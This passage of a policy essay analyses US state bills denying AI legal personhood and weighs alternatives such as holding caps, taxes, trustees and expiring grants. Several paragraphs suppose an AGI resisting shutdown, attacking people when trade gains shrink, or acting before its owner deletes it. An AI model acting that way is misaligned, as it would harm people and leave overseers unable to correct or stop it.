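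Business groups opposed the Missouri bills because of their cost to companies that make AI. The state's Chamber of Commerce told senators that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment. NetChoice, a technology trade group, predicted an "untenable regulatory and liability regime" in its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026). Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the only AI provision to pass that year was a ban on advertising AI as a therapist.

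Oklahoma's House approved a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood by 94 votes to 2, but the Senate never passed it. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, said he may bring back some of his ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states*, 2026).

### What the polls measure

The June 2026 poll that Brakel cites suggests that these bills are popular. Most voters wanted AI to remain a tool, rather than for advanced systems to eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood". That phrase covers everything from having a bank account to voting, so someone who would let an AI system enforce a contract but never vote has no obvious answer. The poll is therefore better evidence of opinion on full personhood than on economic rights.

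Fox News reports that in a survey by Fractl, a Florida marketing firm, 22 per cent of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, and 16 per cent said they had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. Attachment could eventually change people's views on AI rights, but the survey did not test that.

### Whether to ban the rights early

AI Frontiers published an essay against early bans in September 2026, after twelve states had considered such bills. The essay accepts that today's large language models probably should not be legal persons. It objects to deciding now for more capable agents, because ruling out every kind of legal status would prevent small trials to test whether legal penalties would deter them.

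The essay also criticises the newer bills for treating company-style and human-style personhood as the same thing. It favours narrow bans instead, for example on AI voting, on marriage between people and AI systems, or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. But a ban on bank accounts that included those an AI system controls through a company would slow the growth of AI wealth far more than Idaho's whole statute does. It would also prevent much of the trade that Salib and Goldstein expect to keep an AGI peaceful.

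In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, suggests ending each ban after ten years unless legislators renew it, or reviewing it if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. Rost does not think these estimates justify precautions now, but he objects that the laws include no process for correcting them if they turn out to be wrong.

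Rost also fears that the laws will discourage research. He compares them to a 1996 law that stopped America's public health agency from using its money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 per cent, even though the law had not banned such research. The comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because the state laws on AI don't apply to research budgets.

Supporters of early bans can answer that a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken grant of rights. Repealing Idaho's law would take a vote and deprive nobody of property. Withdrawing economic rights after twenty years could mean compensating AI owners, paying their creditors and overcoming opposition from everyone whose income depended on them. Similarly, Claggett says he wants a legal framework in place before the technology outpaces regulation and people exploit loopholes.

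This answer is strong if the danger is a gradual loss of wealth and control, because in a ten-year delay people would lose little except some of the economic growth that the rights might bring. It is weaker if the danger is a violent conflict with an AGI, because Salib and Goldstein want the rights in place before such a system can resist being switched off. North Dakota's legislature normally meets only every second year, so an AGI that expected its owner to delete it might act before legislators could change the law.

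A sunset clause would weaken a ban on AI rights less than the ban's supporters might fear. When the ban expires, AI systems gain no rights, because the ordinary rule that they are property still applies. Judges would regain whatever power they had to change that rule, but legislators could renew the ban before it expires.

### Designs between a ban and full rights

Lawmakers could also grant limited rights or put conditions on AI-run companies. The table shows the likely effect of each design on four of the harms, assuming officials enforce it.

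| Design | Damage that nobody pays for | AI owners' growing share of wealth | Political influence | Difficulty of withdrawing the rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human controller and readable records | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces slightly |
| Registration and identity | Reduces | Leaves | Makes it visible | Reduces |
| Minimum capital and insurance | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
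| Cap on holdings | May worsen | Blocks | Reduces | Reduces |
| Tax on holdings | Leaves | Slows or blocks | Reduces | May worsen |
| Time-limited grant | Leaves | Limits | Reduces | Mostly removes |
| Human trustee | Reduces | Leaves, unless the trust must pay out | Reduces | Reduces |
| Duties on the AI system | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves |

None of these designs would do much for wages, which depend mainly on the price of computing power.

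A human controller with readable records, as Hoel and Aguirre recommend, could spot a fraud and would have a reason to stop it, because he could go to prison. But if an AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day, the controller would need 33 hours to spend one minute on each. The law would have to specify which decisions need a person's approval, such as large loans, land purchases, new subsidiaries and political spending. The controller would still have no claim to the profits, so an AI owner could keep reinvesting them.

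Registration does little by itself to limit wealth or power, but other rules depend on it. Officials cannot tax an AI that owns property, cap its holdings or withdraw its rights without knowing which companies it owns and which model runs them.

Requiring AI systems to have minimum capital and insurance would address the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant has too little money to pay damages. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* is sceptical, because nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do and developers might not give their systems enough money. Victims would usually collect more from the developer, which has far more assets than the AI. A California law protects those claims by preventing defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A capital rule also works against attempts to limit AI wealth, since it requires an AI to accumulate money before it can do business.

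A cap on the property each AI system may own would limit wealth directly, but with a cap of $10 million, a thousand copies of one system could hold $10 billion. The cap would have to apply to the combined property of all entities that share a model or a controller. An AI system that reached the cap could still spend new income, perhaps on advertisements against the cap. Lawmakers could restrict such spending, though American courts might strike the restriction down. A low cap would also leave too little money to compensate the victims of a large accident.

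A moderate tax avoids the last problem and could still stop AI systems' share of wealth from growing. But the more a government relied on the revenue, the harder it would be to end the rights that produced it.

#### Grants that expire

Granting the rights for ten years would limit how much AI systems could accumulate before legislators had to decide again. If AI systems started with 0.01 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 10 per cent a year while total wealth grew by 4 per cent, they would hold about 0.018 per cent after ten years. At 25 and 5 per cent, they would hold about 0.057 per cent. The grant would also have to specify who receives the assets when it ends, and prevent AI systems from moving everything abroad in the final year.

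However, an end date would weaken the safety argument. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AGI that trades once a day can expect to earn 10,950 over ten years, more than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. But once fewer than 1,667 days remain, or about four and a half years, the remaining trades are worth less than an attack. People could foresee this and attack first, and the AGI could foresee that too. To keep the safety benefit, legislators would have to renew the grant long before it expired, and the AGI would have to expect them to.

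#### Money that a trustee holds

A human trustee who held assets for an AI system could refuse an illegal payment, and a court could replace a dishonest trustee. An AI system without legal personhood could not sue the trustee, but many American states let a court appoint someone to enforce a trust that has a purpose but no human beneficiary. A trust would give the system more security than a nominee like Ana would, but less than owning the assets itself.

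The trust could still grow indefinitely. Lawmakers could limit this growth with a rule like the one for American private foundations, which must generally spend about 5 per cent of their investments each year on charitable purposes. If trusts for AI systems had to give the public 5 per cent of their assets each year, their wealth would grow by about 4.5 per cent a year instead of 10. They would then take about 960 years to go from 1 per cent of all wealth to half, compared with 82 years without the rule.

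#### Duties that fall on the AI system

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AGI's rights, such as a ban on influence campaigns. These duties deal with political power more directly than any of the financial rules, but they would not prevent an AGI from becoming very rich through ordinary business. Utah would have to amend its law before imposing them on the system itself, because the state has banned obligations for AI as well as rights.

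### A foreign company that buys farmland

Suppose an AI system runs a company in a country where companies must have a human administrator but don't need shareholders. The administrator earns $500 a month for signing whatever the system sends him. The company offers to buy a 1,000-hectare wheat farm in North Dakota, and the farmer accepts.

North Dakota's personhood law would not stop the sale, because the buyer is a company. The state's code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts a foreign corporation or LLC as an "organization" and therefore as a "person". The laws in Utah, Idaho and Tennessee would not stop a similar sale either.

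A law like Missouri's SB 1474 probably wouldn't cover this company either. The human administrator holds the office of manager, and the company holds title to the land. A court would also normally look to the law of the company's home country to decide who manages it. To cover this company, the bill would have to say that an AI system manages a company whenever a person routinely signs the system's decisions without reviewing them.

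A rule that requires a human controller has the same weakness. Decision records would help, because they might show that the administrator approved forty farm purchases in one afternoon. The company could keep those records abroad, but the county could refuse to register a sale until it received them.

Registration would work only if the state required the name of someone entitled to the profits. Under the European Union's anti-money-laundering rules, a company that cannot identify a human owner may name a senior manager instead. If North Dakota used that rule, the administrator's name would be enough.

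Minimum capital and insurance requirements would not prevent the purchase, since a rich company could meet them. Salib and Goldstein's duties would not prevent it either, because buying a farm is lawful trade. North Dakota could not make another country's grant of rights expire, but it could limit such companies to short leases and could also require them to put land in a local trust.

A tax on the company's land would be easy to collect, because land cannot be moved out of the state and the county can sell it if the owner does not pay. But human farmers pay ordinary property tax too, so only a surcharge on owners without human beneficiaries would slow the company's purchases in particular.

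The most effective rules predate AI. North Dakota's corporate farming law, which voters approved in 1932, still bars most companies from owning or leasing farmland. It makes an exception for businesses owned by members of one family, but a company without shareholders cannot qualify. Minnesota generally requires American citizens or permanent residents to hold at least 80 per cent of the ultimate interest in a company that buys farmland. Both rules work because they apply according to who owns the company, regardless of who or what manages it.

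Even these rules have gaps. North Dakota lets companies buy farmland for some industrial purposes, so the AI-run company might be able to buy the wheat fields if it planned to put solar panels on them. In Minnesota, it could find a compliant citizen to hold all its shares, though she could have the land sold at any time.
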